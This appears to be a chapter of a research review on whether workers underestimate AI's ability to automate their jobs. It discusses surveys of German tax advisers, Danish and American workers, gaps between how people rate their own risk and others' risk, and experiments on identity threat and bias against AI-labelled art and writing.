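If workers guess low because they are afraid for their jobs, people who profit from automation should guess higher. A survey of German tax advisers by Brüll and colleagues, conducted between November 2024 and April 2025, offers a partial test. Three quarters of the 1,736 respondents were self-employed, and the median firm had nine employees. Respondents estimated what share of core tasks machines could do in four occupations, including their own and those of the clerks and assistants tax firms employ. The benchmark was again the Job-Futuromat.

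| Occupation | Benchmark | Respondents who guessed below it | Average rise after seeing all four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% | 99.3% | 13.1 points |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% | 93.9% | 12.2 points |
| Tax adviser | 62% | 97.7% | 9.1 points |
| Auditor | 57% | 89.1% | 9.3 points |

The 99.3 percent for clerks is weaker evidence of underestimation than it looks, because nobody can guess above 100. Still, the advisers underestimated all four occupations, even though ChatGPT had been out for two years.

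Unlike workers whose own jobs are threatened, tax advisers stood to gain financially from automating their clerks' work. Clerks were scarce, and a firm that automates their tasks can serve more clients. The advisers seem to have understood this once they saw the benchmarks. Brüll and colleagues estimate that the average change in beliefs raised expected profit growth by 2.6 percentage points and expected wage growth by only 0.3. The law also gives advisers some protection, since only a licensed adviser may prepare certain filings and a government schedule fixes many fees. If people believed whatever suited their financial interest, tax advisers would have overrated how much clerical work AI can automate.

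Fear for one's own job therefore can't be the only cause of low guesses. One possible cause is ignorance, since more than two thirds of the smallest firms never used generative AI. Another is that the benchmark misses part of the work. Some clients still hand over a year's receipts in a box, and many advisers, when asked why they still hired clerks, said that tax advice is a people business and that clients want confidentiality, personal explanations and human contact.

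The advisers' beliefs about their own occupation changed in an odd way. Brüll and colleagues measured learning with a model in which people take a weighted average of their old belief and the experts' figure:

- new belief = (1 − λ) × old belief + λ × benchmark

Here λ is the learning rate, which is 0 for someone who ignores the benchmark figure and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. The benchmark for tax advisers is 62 percent, so if λ is 0.3, someone who first guessed 10 percent should raise their guess by 15.6 points, and someone who first guessed 50 percent by only 3.6. The people who were furthest off should move the most. The researchers found this pattern clearly for clerks and assistants, and less clearly for auditors. For tax advisers, λ was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

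Nearly all the respondents were tax advisers, so this was the only one of the four occupations in which they were judging their own work. They raised their estimates by 9.1 points on average, which suggests they weren't being defensive, since people in denial would not have raised them at all. But the advisers with the lowest guesses did not raise theirs clearly more than the rest did. One reason may be that people who know their own work well have less to learn from an outside score. Brüll and colleagues suggest stronger convictions or the perceived complexity of the job as other possible reasons.

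### What Danish workers thought of early ChatGPT

In *The Adoption of ChatGPT*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) report an experiment in Denmark. Between November 2023 and January 2024, they invited 100,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including journalists, teachers, accountants and software developers, and 29 percent responded. Each worker considered six tasks from their occupation and judged whether ChatGPT could halve the time these took without loss of quality, the same test that Eloundou and colleagues used for direct exposure. The results are now out of date because they concern GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version at the time.

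On average, workers thought ChatGPT could do this in 37 percent of tasks for a typical colleague, but in only 32 percent for themselves. Those who thought it was less useful to them than to the average worker mainly cited their own level of expertise and worries about mistakes. Both reasons are plausible. Early studies had found that ChatGPT helped less skilled workers the most, so an expert was right to expect smaller savings. But the respondents were broadly representative of their occupations, so they can't all have been more expert than average.

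A randomly chosen group of workers then saw experts' judgments of the same tasks, with a short explanation of each. This narrowed the gap between the workers' beliefs and the experts' by 15 percent, and more than half of the effect remained two weeks later. Yet these workers were no more likely to have used ChatGPT in the meantime.

People had less reason to resist the experts here than in the German survey, because saving time is not obviously bad news for a worker, yet they still moved only a small part of the way towards the experts' view. People seem to revise their beliefs only modestly in such experiments, whether or not the news is threatening, which makes it harder to read the German workers' incomplete revision as a sign of denial.

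Humlum and Vestergaard also asked why people did not intend to use ChatGPT for tasks where they believed it would save time. The most common answers were that they needed training (43 percent) and that their employer restricted its use (35 percent). Fewer than 10 percent mentioned a fear of becoming redundant or of becoming dependent on the technology. That is only weak evidence that fear didn't matter, since people reasoning defensively are unlikely to report it.

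### Other people's jobs

People tend to rate AI as a smaller threat to their own job than to other people's, and the difference between 32 and 37 percent is a small example. Researchers use various names for this pattern, which is called the own-other gap here. It predates ChatGPT. In a 2015 Pew Research Center survey cited in *Debating the Future of Work*, 65 percent of American workers expected robots and computers to replace a large proportion of human labour, while 80 percent expected their own job to survive the next 50 years with little change.

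Such comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem. A person can consistently believe that AI threatens jobs in general but not their own, and many people who believe this will be right. The gap suggests a mistake only when it appears in the average across a whole workforce, because each worker's job is also one of the jobs that the others are judging. Even then, it doesn't show which of the two estimates is wrong.

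In *Invulnerability bias in perceptions of artificial intelligence's future impact on employment*, Barrera-Jimenez, Arroyo-Barriguete and colleagues (2025) asked 201 people how much AI would affect their own job and the jobs of others. Respondents expected a larger effect on others, which the researchers call invulnerability bias. The bias was largest in healthcare, law and public administration, and smaller in technology jobs and among people who knew more about AI. But only 31.8 percent expected the impact on their own job to be more positive than the impact on others' jobs. If respondents had been looking for comfort, they might have been expected to predict a more positive impact on their own jobs as well as a smaller one.

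The link with knowledge suggests that ignorance contributes to the gap, though people who know a lot about AI also tend to work in different jobs from those who know little. A nurse who expects AI to change other jobs more than nursing may also be right. The researchers recruited through social media, so the sample can't represent any workforce.

Other recent work adds little so far. *Other People's Problems*, a conference abstract from August 2026, proposes the term "comparative AI optimism" and describes surveys of music professionals and undergraduates. The professionals rated the threat to creative-industry jobs, and the students rated the threat to academic skills, both for themselves and for others. Data collection was still under way, and the abstract mentions only preliminary support for a gap between the ratings for self and others. Poland Insight's *AI Won't Replace Me* reports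 that people in Poland see more risk from AI for groups more distant from themselves. Brandsit's *AI will take everyone's job but mine* describes a similar increase from loved ones to residents of the same city to citizens of the world. Part of that increase could reflect group size, because AI is more likely to take at least one person's job in a city than in a family.

Heß and Miano's survey is much stronger evidence because it is large and has an outside benchmark for workers' estimates about both their own and other occupations. Respondents estimated the share of tasks that machines or AI could do in their own occupation and in four alternatives. The researchers chose three of the alternatives because they were similar to the respondent's occupation, and the fourth because many people move into it.

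On average, workers guessed that their own occupation was 28 percent automatable and the alternatives 38 percent. Experts scored the two almost equally, at about 55 and 54 percent. Workers' guesses were therefore too low for both by the experts' standard, but they were further off for their own occupation (27 points) than for the alternatives (16 points). Their guesses also varied less with the experts' scores when they judged their own occupation. When the experts' score was 10 points higher, the guess was 1.9 points higher for an alternative occupation but only 0.9 points higher for the worker's own.

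Heß and Miano suggest that motivated reasoning about one's own occupation may explain the difference. That is consistent with the result, but their experiment didn't randomise how much people had at stake. The response to the scores may also have been weaker because people had only one occupation of their own to rate, whereas they rated four alternatives one after another and could compare them.

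### What workers know that outsiders don't

Workers could also rate AI as less capable in their own jobs than in other people's because they know their own tasks better. Suppose that a translator and an accountant each have a job description with ten tasks, and that software looks able to do five of them. The translator knows that two of the five go wrong in practice, perhaps because clients keep changing their minds about what they want, and the accountant knows of two similar problems in accounting. Since neither knows about the other's problems, each would count three tasks that software can do in their own job and five in the other's.

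Two workers could each say that software can do 30 percent of their own job and 50 percent of the other's, without being influenced by a wish to feel safe. If software can actually do 30 percent of each job, both workers are right about their own job and overrate what software can do in the other's. Experts who work from written job descriptions would put both jobs at 50 percent, so in a survey both workers would also appear to underrate AI in their own jobs.

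In *Technostress and generative AI in the workplace* (2025), almost none of the young professionals interviewed thought generative AI directly threatened their job. One argued that it lacks background information and doesn't know how everything fits together. Another expected some jobs to die out, such as those at transcription agencies, which the speaker had often worked with. We can't tell from the interview whether the first person had identified a real limitation or just found the idea reassuring.

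This explanation also assumes that outsiders mostly overlook the parts of a job that are hard to automate. Workers can also know about hidden shortcuts. An accountant may have a spreadsheet that already does half of the work, and would then give a higher estimate for their own job than the experts did. If hidden shortcuts were as common as hidden difficulties, private knowledge would make workers' estimates more varied but wouldn't lower the average. Written job descriptions probably leave out more difficulties than shortcuts, such as calming an angry client or noticing that a form makes no sense, but none of these studies measured this.

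In Heß and Miano's survey, people who had been in their current job for longer than the median underestimated their occupation's automation potential by about 3 points more than others did. This doesn't settle whether economic threat lowered their estimates, because they knew the job better and also had more to lose.

People who recently changed occupations could help separate the two explanations. Someone who moved from translation to accounting last year knows both jobs from the inside but depends only on accounting for a living. This person should rate AI's ability low in both jobs if private knowledge produces the gap, but only in accounting if motivated reasoning does.

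Workers may not need to deny what AI can do to feel safe. Most of Heß and Miano's respondents expected automation to raise their earnings or leave them unchanged. That belief may also be wishful, but it is about pay rather than about what AI can do, and someone who holds it can hear, without feeling threatened, that a machine could do half of their tasks.

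## Are workers in exposed occupations more afraid of replacement?

In most surveys, workers in exposed occupations feel somewhat less safe from replacement than everyone else. If they protected themselves by believing that AI can't do their work, they should feel at least as safe. The most detailed figures are American. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed 25,146 people in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. They measured perceived job risk by asking for the probability of losing one's job to generative AI within the next two years.

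The average answer was 20 percent. Workers in more exposed occupations, as measured by the β score of Eloundou and colleagues, averaged 21 percent, compared with 16 percent for those in less exposed occupations. People who used generative AI at work averaged 25 percent, compared with 18 percent for those who didn't. Taken literally, these are large risks. A 20 percent chance over two years is about 11 percent a year, close to the 13 percent chance that American workers gave of losing their job within a year for any reason in a 2024 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

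The first survey wave did not include the question. In the next four, only people who used generative AI at work were asked it, and everyone was asked only in the last wave, in March 2026. Non-users' answers therefore all come from one month, while users' answers span about a year. If the 25 percent figure combines all those waves, part of the gap between users and non-users could reflect when they were asked.

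The averages also combine people who feel almost completely safe with people who don't. Among non-users, 53 percent put the risk below 5 percent, compared with 40 percent of users. Given the overall averages of 18 and 25 percent, the remaining non-users must have averaged between 33 and 38 percent and the remaining users between 38 and 42. At least half of the gap between the overall averages comes from the smaller share of users who feel almost completely safe.

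SHRM, an American association of human resources professionals, found a similar split in 2025. It surveyed 20,262 workers and analysed the 46 occupations with the most respondents. In those occupations, 39 percent of workers saw no chance that generative AI would displace their job within five years, and most put the chance at 10 percent or less. Expectations of displacement were highest in computing and mathematical jobs, and they correlated strongly with SHRM's own estimates of each occupation's risk. In Lergetporer's survey, German workers' guesses about automatability barely followed the experts' scores, but SHRM compared typical answers across occupations, and individual errors largely cancel out in such a comparison.

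### Does using AI at work make people more afraid?

Hartley and colleagues think workers learn what AI can replace by watching it do the core tasks of their job. Among people who used AI at work, perceived job risk was 3.2 points higher for every ten additional hours of use a week. This association held within broad occupational groups and after adjusting for age, gender, race and education.

In the same study, users with above-median fear of replacement were more likely than those with below-median fear to use AI for programming (16.9 percent against 12.8) and technology design (18.9 against 12.9). The less fearful were much more likely to use it for writing (48.5 percent against 33.9). A possible explanation is that programmers see AI do the job itself, while people who draft emails with it see it only speed up their work.

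The survey didn't ask which tasks were core to a job, though, and writing is a core task for some people. Secretaries and marketing agents were among those who used AI most for writing, and the AI users among them put their risk at 28 and 38 percent, above the average for all users. Lawyers also used it heavily for writing but put their risk at 11 percent. These groups are very small, with only 14 marketing agents in the whole survey. Using AI for writing therefore isn't reassuring in itself, though it isn't always alarming even when writing is a core task. Lawyers perhaps feel safer because they have a licence and clients who want someone to be responsible.

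People who use AI for many hours may also have riskier jobs. The major groups in the US occupational classification are so broad that one contains translators, photographers and professional athletes. A translator who spends thirty hours a week correcting machine output probably has more to fear than a photographer who asks a chatbot for captions, regardless of what either has learned from using the software.

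Fear could also cause heavy use, if worried workers practise with AI to keep up. Or a struggling employer could cause both, by pushing staff to use AI while looking for savings. Hartley and colleagues raise this possibility when they study layoffs, so they don't use actual adoption to predict job losses. The same objection applies when they explain fear by hours of AI use.

The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. The median user spent five hours a week with AI, which at 3.2 points per ten hours accounts for only 1.6 points of the 7-point gap in fear between users and non-users. Perhaps people learn the most in their first few hours of use, but it seems at least as likely that people who use AI at work differed from non-users before they started.

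### Have the fears come true?

Hartley and colleagues also tested whether exposed occupations were losing jobs, by comparing how outcomes changed after ChatGPT's release in occupations with different β scores. They found no statistically significant effect on job postings, moves from work into unemployment or moves out of the labour force. They conclude that the fears have not come true so far, but say they can't tell whether workers have misread the technology or correctly foreseen losses still to come.

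The timing of the data alone makes it impossible to judge whether the forecasts are accurate. The data on job postings end in February 2025, around the time of the first survey wave that included the question, and the data on job losses end in late 2025. The earliest two-year forecasts run until early 2027, and those from March 2026 run until March 2028.

The estimates are also too imprecise to show that there was no effect. A ten-point increase in the share of workers predicted to use AI, equivalent to a difference of about 0.3 in β, was associated with a rise of 0.14 percentage points in the monthly rate of moving into unemployment. The baseline rate is about 1.1 percent, and the upper end of the confidence interval for the rise is 0.37 points. Over 24 months, 0.14 points a month adds up to about 3 points, and 0.37 to almost 9. Workers in more exposed occupations rated their risk only 5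 points higher than other workers did, so the data can't rule out that they were right about the difference.

A comparison between occupations can't show whether the overall average of 20 percent is too high, because it would miss job losses that hit all occupations equally. But if a fifth of American workers were to lose their jobs to AI within two years, total layoffs would probably show some sign of it fairly soon.

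One check did find an effect. When the researchers replaced β with an exposure score from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, postings fell by a significant 11 percent for each ten points of predicted use. Hartley and colleagues put little weight on this because Anthropic bases its score largely on what people already do with Claude, and firms under pressure to cut labour costs may use AI the most.

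AI may affect employment more through hiring than through layoffs. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), since updated with data to mid-2026, compared American occupations whose exposure rose by different amounts as the models improved. For each standard deviation of extra exposure, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 percent between early 2023 and early 2026. Their unemployment rate did not rise, which suggests that fewer young people were entering these occupations. A drop in hiring wouldn't bear out workers' forecasts of losing their own jobs, but it would make a lost job harder to replace, and someone who sees their employer stop hiring juniors has a sensible reason to worry.

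### Surveys in which users are calmer

Another American survey, of more than 1,500 workers, found that those who use AI are much less worried than those who don't. The results appear in *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, by the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a think tank. The survey probably took place in 2025, since it asked about earnings in 2024. The share who called AI a threat to jobs in general was 31 points higher among non-users than users, and the share who called it a threat to their own career was 18 points higher. EIG suggests that using AI works as a kind of exposure therapy, by making its current limits obvious or showing people how it could help them.

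Florian Stoeckel and colleagues found a similar pattern when they surveyed more than 11,000 adults in eight European countries in spring 2025, according to the University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security*. In the UK, 48 percent of non-users saw generative AI as a threat to their job security, compared with 21 percent of users. In Hungary the figures were 29 and 16 percent.

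| Survey | Question about one's own work | Non-users are people who | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartley and colleagues | Chance of losing one's job to generative AI within two years | don't use it at work | 25% on average | 18% on average |
| EIG | Threat, opportunity or neutral for one's career | use no AI at work or at home | about 18% say threat | about 36% say threat |
| University of Exeter, UK figures | Threat, opportunity or both for one's job security | don't use generative AI | 21% say threat | 48% say threat |

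(EIG gives the 18-point gap and an overall figure of 24 percent. The two percentages in the table follow from those if the gap is a simple difference between the groups.)

The surveys define non-users differently, but that probably isn't enough to explain the conflict. Someone who uses ChatGPT only at home counts as a non-user for Hartley and as a user for EIG. About 28 percent of EIG's sample seem to be in this group. Under Hartley's definition, EIG's gap would disappear only if about 10 percent of these home users saw a threat to their career, compared with 24 percent of people who used AI at work, and it would reverse only if the home users' share were even lower.

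The wording of the question probably matters more. Hartley and colleagues asked only about the chance of a loss, whereas EIG made people choose between a threat, an opportunity and no real effect. A translator who uses AI every day might see a 25 percent chance of losing their job and a 75 percent chance of earning more by working faster. They would report some fear in Hartley's survey but could still answer "opportunity" in EIG's. A cook who has never used AI may see little chance of being replaced by it but can't think of any way it would help, so they would answer either "threat" or "no real effect". EIG's question also covered career opportunities and job satisfaction, which people can expect AI to make worse even if they don't expect to lose their jobs.

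Two studies of Claude users support this explanation, because they found both patterns among one company's customers. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), researchers had Claude read open-ended interviews and identify people who said their role was already being replaced or likely would be soon. Excluding people whom AI had slowed down, those whose work had sped up more were more likely to say this. A later survey, reported by Anthropic (2026) in June, asked roughly 9,700 users whether AI would have a good effect on their job security, pay and other aspects of work over the next year. The people who most often handed whole tasks to Claude were the most optimistic. Neither sample represents workers in general, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in happy customers. Still, heavy use was associated with more fear in the study that looked for talk of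 replacement and with more hope in the one that asked about benefits.

Selection could also explain why EIG's AI users were so calm. Workers who thought good jobs were hard to find, thought America no longer valued hard work, or disliked their career were 9 to 15 points more likely to see AI as a threat to their career. Together, such attitudes explained more of the variation in worry than AI use did. A gloomy view of work may lead a person both to avoid AI and to fear it, in which case avoiding AI would not be the cause of the fear.

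Researchers have to assign AI use at random to find out what effect it has. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) ran such an experiment in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age adults in the UK who had ChatGPT accounts. Participants improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged how persuasive two texts were and answered questions about a complex text. The researchers encouraged 504 participants to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. They had predicted that using it would make people more afraid of losing their job to technology, but it made no difference. Using ChatGPT made people 5 to 8 points more likely to see AI as good for people like them and good on balance.

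Using ChatGPT improved participants' general view of AI, which fits EIG's finding better than Hartley's. But half an hour with a chatbot is very different from a year of watching one take over part of a job. Most participants also had some experience with ChatGPT already, and the version used in the study is now obsolete. The University of St.Gallen notes that perceived job risk may rise as AI becomes more powerful and more companies use it.

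The average also hid differences within subgroups in a related fear, losing one's job to a person with better technological skills. Among participants without a degree, 14 percent of those who used ChatGPT thought this likely, compared with 6 percent of those who didn't. Among women, it was 7 percent of users and 13 percent of non-users. These groups are small, and the result would need to be repeated before anyone builds on it.

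### Occupation, education and gender in other countries

In recent surveys about AI, office workers and graduates often report the most fear, which reverses the usual picture of automation. In the survey behind Jacobs's *What is Work For?* (2026), 40 percent of white-collar workers were concerned about replacement, compared with 29 percent of manual and service workers. For *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), King's College London surveyed 1,215 British workers that April. Most weren't worried about their own jobs, but 45 percent of graduates were, compared with 34 percent of non-graduates (Workplace Journal, *Majority of UK workers fear AI will cut jobs, KCL study finds*, 2026). In a Saudi survey described in *Generative AI in Saudi Arabia* (2026), fear of job loss was modest overall and highest among people with a master's degree.

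Older surveys about robots tend to show the opposite, with less educated people more afraid. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Will AI Take My Job?*, found this pattern in 48,403 interviews from 16 Latin American countries between 2017 and 2023. The trend over time means little because the questions changed from year to year, and fear peaked in 2018, when the survey asked whether robots could take the respondent's job *or a family member's*. The difference by education makes sense if people were picturing a machine on a factory floor.

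The kind of technology can't explain every disagreement. Stoeckel's survey asked about generative AI, yet 58 percent of British people who called themselves working class saw it as a threat to their job security, compared with 32 percent of those who called themselves middle or upper class. The gap may again come from asking people to choose between threat and opportunity. Working-class respondents may have less exposed jobs but also less reason to expect any benefit. EIG's question had similar options, and people earning under $50,000 were also more likely to see a threat to their career. If this explanation is right, workers in exposed jobs are more likely to say they might be replaced, but people who expect to gain little from AI are more likely to call it a threat when the alternative is an opportunity.

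Differences by gender are smaller and less consistent. In Stoeckel's survey, 41 percent of British women and 34 percent of men saw a threat to their job security. EIG found that women were about 10 percentage points more likely than men to see a threat to jobs in general, but no clear gender difference in seeing a threat to their own careers. Haslberger and colleagues found no gender difference in fear of losing a job to technology.

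Fear also varies between countries in ways that are hard to explain by exposure. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (Armstrong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an Amazon-funded survey of more than 9,000 workers in nine rich countries, conducted in January 2024. The survey covered robots and other new technologies as well as AI. Americans were the most pessimistic. Workers in France, Germany, Italy and Spain expected the best effects on pay and job security, and the researchers note that these countries have strong social safety nets. A French translator and an American one could have the same opinion of machine translation, but the American could fear it more because she would lose more if she lost her job.

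### What this implies for defensive denial

If workers responded to economic threat with defensive denial, those with the most to lose would perceive little risk to their jobs. Hartley and colleagues and SHRM both found the reverse. In Anthropic's interviews, too, people in the most exposed quarter mentioned a threat to their job three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter. Denial therefore can't be the main response to exposure, at least when people are judging whether they will keep their job.

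Ford (2026), in *Substance or Spectacle?*, tried to test denial more directly, using a Pew Research Center survey of 5,145 American workers from December 2022. Most people expected AI to have a major impact on workers in general, but far fewer expected one on themselves. Ford reasoned that people in denial would use their experience of AI's failings to reassure themselves, so heavy users should be less likely to extend the general worry to themselves. But among workers who expected a major impact on workers generally, 59 percent of heavy users expected one on themselves, compared with 49 percent of light users.

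Ford calls this concern, but the question was about impact, and a major impact can be welcome. Black and Hispanic workers, for instance, were more likely than white workers to expect a major impact, which Ford links to their past exposure to labour market disruption. Yet Armstrong and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic Americans were far more optimistic than others about what automation would do to their jobs. The data also come from the weeks after ChatGPT's release, when heavy users of "AI" were mostly using something other than ChatGPT. Ford acknowledges that these heavy users may also have had more exposed jobs.

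This evidence doesn't rule out a weaker form of denial. The 5-point difference between more and less exposed American workers is small, and nobody knows how large it would be if workers judged their risk accurately. If AI actually made exposed workers 15 points more likely to lose their jobs, they could be denying two thirds of that added risk and still appear more afraid than less exposed workers.

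People's fear of AI also doesn't reliably show what they think it can do. Some of the artists and writers in Anthropic's interviews found AI too rigid to help with their own work but still feared that its spread would leave them with less work. The Claude users who delegated most believed AI could do the largest share of their tasks, and they were the most hopeful about their job security. An artist who underestimates AI could be in denial about the technology and still be realistic about the market for their work.

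Researchers could learn more by asking exposed workers both what AI can do and how safe they feel from replacement, and by comparing those who use AI with those who avoid it. If denial is common, it should be easiest to find among exposed workers who avoid AI, because nothing they see at work contradicts them. They should rate AI as incapable and feel safe. EIG's non-users were more worried than its users, so if people were avoiding AI to feel less worried, it doesn't seem to have reassured them.

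## What happens when AI threatens a profession's identity or the idea of human uniqueness?

A translator with a guaranteed salary would lose no money if software began to translate better than she does, but she might still mind a great deal, because she spent years learning a skill that few people have and her colleagues respect her for it. Professionals can therefore have a motive to underrate AI even when their incomes are secure.

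### What professionals can lose besides pay

In *Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior*, Yang (2026) uses a theory that distinguishes three kinds of identity threat. A threat to *value* lowers the esteem attached to an identity. For example, a translator might lose clients' respect. A threat to *meanings* undermines a person's understanding of what the identity involves, so the translator might no longer know what a translator's role is. A threat to *enactment* takes away the activities that express the identity, so the translator might have no more books to translate.

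Researchers usually measure these threats with questionnaires. Yang surveyed employees in three waves, asking how likely they thought AI was to replace their occupation and how bad that would be. Those who saw a higher risk identified less with their profession, found their work less meaningful and felt less secure in their job. All three were linked to withdrawal, such as making less effort. Yang did not randomly assign participants to different levels of threat, so people who were already losing interest in their profession may have been gloomier about its future. Yang also treats job insecurity as a form of identity threat, because people need the work to express the identity. That makes sense in theory, but the same answer can then reflect a fear for one's income or for one's identity. *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation* (Malecki et al., 2025) distinguishes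 between these fears when discussing reactions to AI art, as Złotowski and colleagues did with robots.

An experiment can threaten people's sense of competence without affecting their pay. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025), 761 full-time American workers imagined preparing a presentation for a client. They imagined either asking ChatGPT or a colleague for help, or being offered help without asking. Unrequested offers threatened people's sense of themselves as competent and independent more than requested help did. When people had asked for help, ChatGPT's was more threatening than a colleague's. In a second experiment with 571 people, unrequested AI help was again more threatening than requested AI help. In both experiments, unrequested AI help also lowered people's expectations of how useful AI would be to them.

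Harari and Amir attribute the lower expectations to the threat, but they randomised the kind of help, not the feeling of threat. A person who gets an unwanted pop-up may reasonably conclude that the software will be a nuisance, whether or not they feel threatened.

Artists and writers also have reason to resent how AI is trained. Scientific American reports that when Christie's sold a collection of AI-generated art in early 2025, more than 6,000 artists protested that the models had learned from copyrighted images without permission. The magazine also cites a survey in which more than half of British novelists thought AI could end their career. If an illustrator calls an AI picture worthless, she may be worried about money, proud of her craft or angry about what she sees as theft, and researchers can't tell which from a rating scale.

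### The "AI Effect"

AI can also threaten people who have no craft to defend, by doing things that once seemed to set humans apart. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin examined this in five studies with 5,111 people, which they describe in an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists. In the first study, they sorted human attributes into those people thought AI shared, such as logic, memory and language, and those people thought distinctively human, such as humour, personality and beliefs. In the other four, some participants read an article about advances in AI, while others read about something else, such as trees, or read nothing. All then rated how essential various attributes were to being human.

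People who had read about AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human than people who had not. Santoro and Monin call this the "AI Effect". Those who had read about AI did not rate logic, memory or language as less essential.

This is a change in what people value, and it doesn't involve denying what AI can do. A translator could likewise accept that software gets a sentence's meaning right and decide that the real art is finding an author's voice. She would have protected her professional identity without believing anything false about the software. She would go wrong only if she then assumed, without checking, that software can't imitate a voice.

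The effect may not require a threat, because someone who has just read about AI and is then asked what is essential to being human will naturally think about how the two differ. The experiments took place in the months before ChatGPT became widely known. Santoro and Monin wonder whether people who now use such tools routinely still feel threatened, and what will happen as AI comes to share more of the traits considered distinctively human.

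### Art and writing with an AI label

If people want to keep creativity for humans, we would expect them to think less of a picture once they learn that a machine made it. In four experiments with 1,708 people, reported in *Defending humankind*, Millet, Buehler and colleagues (2023) found that participants liked the same artwork less when it was labeled as made by AI instead of a human, because they saw it as less creative and felt less awe. The effect was stronger among people who believed that creativity is uniquely human. In *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works*, Petrova (2026) describes later experiments in which the loss of awe also reduced people's empathy for the subjects of the art.

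Millet and colleagues argue that people devalue AI art to defend a worldview in which only humans are creative. But as in Hemesath and Tepe's experiments, people may just be applying a belief they already hold, whether or not they feel threatened. To separate these explanations, an experiment would need to challenge the belief for a random half of participants and test whether they then judged AI art more harshly than the other half.

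Economic threat doesn't seem to be the main cause of bias against AI art. In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, people rated art lower when it was labelled as AI-made, whether or not their education or profession involved art or technology. The penalty was largest for skill and monetary value, and much weaker when participants didn't compare human and AI art directly. People also found art labelled as human-made more creative if they had seen art labelled as AI-made, much as readers in Santoro and Monin's experiments rated human attributes more highly after reading about AI.

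Researchers disagree about how much readers mark down writing they believe involved AI. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants, who consistently rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had written it or helped write it. *Know Your Author* (2026) found that an AI label didn't reliably change readers' evaluations of short stories, although readers with a negative attitude to AI were less willing to recommend them. The second study was not designed to detect small effects, so both results could be right if the penalty is small. The penalty may also be smaller outside the laboratory. In PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep*, a researcher who pooled earlier experiments on visual art says the bias seemed particularly strong in online studies.

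### Rating the work and rating the machine

These experiments measure how much people value a work, which is different from what they believe AI can do. Someone may pay less for a machine-knitted jumper than for a handmade one without thinking the machine knits badly. In *Know Your Author*, readers assumed that a story labelled as AI-written had taken less time to write, and they tended to enjoy a story less if they thought it had taken less time. They were right about the time, but writing a decent story quickly is little evidence that AI lacks ability.

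Studies that don't label art as human-made or AI-made come closer to measuring its quality. In *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, people who saw no labels preferred AI-generated art to human paintings in a similar style. This makes it hard to attribute the penalty for art labeled as AI-made to visible flaws in the pictures.

*Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test from late 2024 in which 11,123 people judged whether humans had made each of 50 unlabelled pictures. AI had made 26 of them, and the median participant got 60 percent right. People who had chosen a picture as their favourite were 22 percentage points more likely than others to judge it human-made, after accounting for how readily each person judged pictures human. The difference was similar for AI and human pictures.

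People can see a lot of good AI art and still have a low opinion of AI if they mistake much of that art for human work. Suppose an illustrator sees ten excellent and ten poor AI pictures online, none of them labelled. She thinks humans made seven of the excellent ones and three of the poor ones. Of the ten she recognises as AI, three are excellent, so she concludes that AI succeeds 30 percent of the time, when the true figure is 50 percent. She may weigh every picture fairly and still never learn how good AI is.

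Similarly, the participants who disliked AI art the most chose an AI picture as their favourite less often than those who liked it the most (47 percent against 60), but when they did, they were more likely to think a human had made it. In every group, whatever its attitude to AI art, between a third and two fifths of people chose an AI-made favourite that they believed a human had made. Chen and colleagues can't say whether believing a human had made a picture led people to like it, or the reverse. Participants chose their favourite only after judging all 50 pictures.

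### The turn to creative skills

Workers who feel threatened by AI can also change what they offer employers. Monica Gamez-Djokic, Adam Waytz and Maryam Kouchaki ran nine studies with 2,320 participants in total, including the cover-letter experiment that Kellogg Insight describes. In a pilot study, most people thought automation was less likely to replace creative skills than basic technical ones, and that it would make creative work more important. In later experiments, engineering and science students and professional graphic designers who read about competing with AI leaned towards creativity courses over technical ones. Other participants were more drawn to an employer with a creative culture after reading about automation than after reading about foreign workers.

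The researchers ran two more experiments in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. People still preferred to highlight creative skills after reading that generative AI could produce creative work.

That could be wishful thinking. In the last experiment, some participants read that AI was especially good at creative tasks and others that it was especially good at analytical ones, yet both groups favoured creative skills. People choosing purely by what AI can't do should have moved away from whichever skill it had supposedly mastered. (Everyone in this experiment read about competition from AI, so it can't show that the threat caused the preference.)

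But choosing creativity can also make strategic sense. A graphic designer can believe that AI makes excellent posters and still expect firms to hire people with ideas to direct it. Gamez-Djokic told Kellogg Insight that the choice is more about "strategic positioning in the job market" than about feeling more creative. She also told Dolan (2025), in *Fears about AI push workers to embrace creativity over coding*, that participants did not favour social skills in the same way, although they thought these were hard to automate too. People looking only for reassurance should have favoured both.

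Strategy therefore seems to explain more of the result than denial does. Emphasising creativity may still be a bad strategy, since nobody tested whether it helps people get hired, and the choices were mostly hypothetical. Participants may also have relied on an old assumption about machines that one paragraph about generative AI was not enough to change.

### When professionals and laypeople judge the same work

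The best way to test whether a profession affects judgements of AI would be to show the same AI output to professionals and laypeople, and tell a random half of each group that AI made it. Professionals might give lower ratings in both conditions because they notice more faults. But if the label lowered their ratings more than laypeople's, their skill at noticing faults couldn't explain the difference. Asscher and Glikson's experiment with translators and non-translators came close to this design, and both groups gave lower ratings to a translation attributed to a machine. Most other studies use only part of this design.

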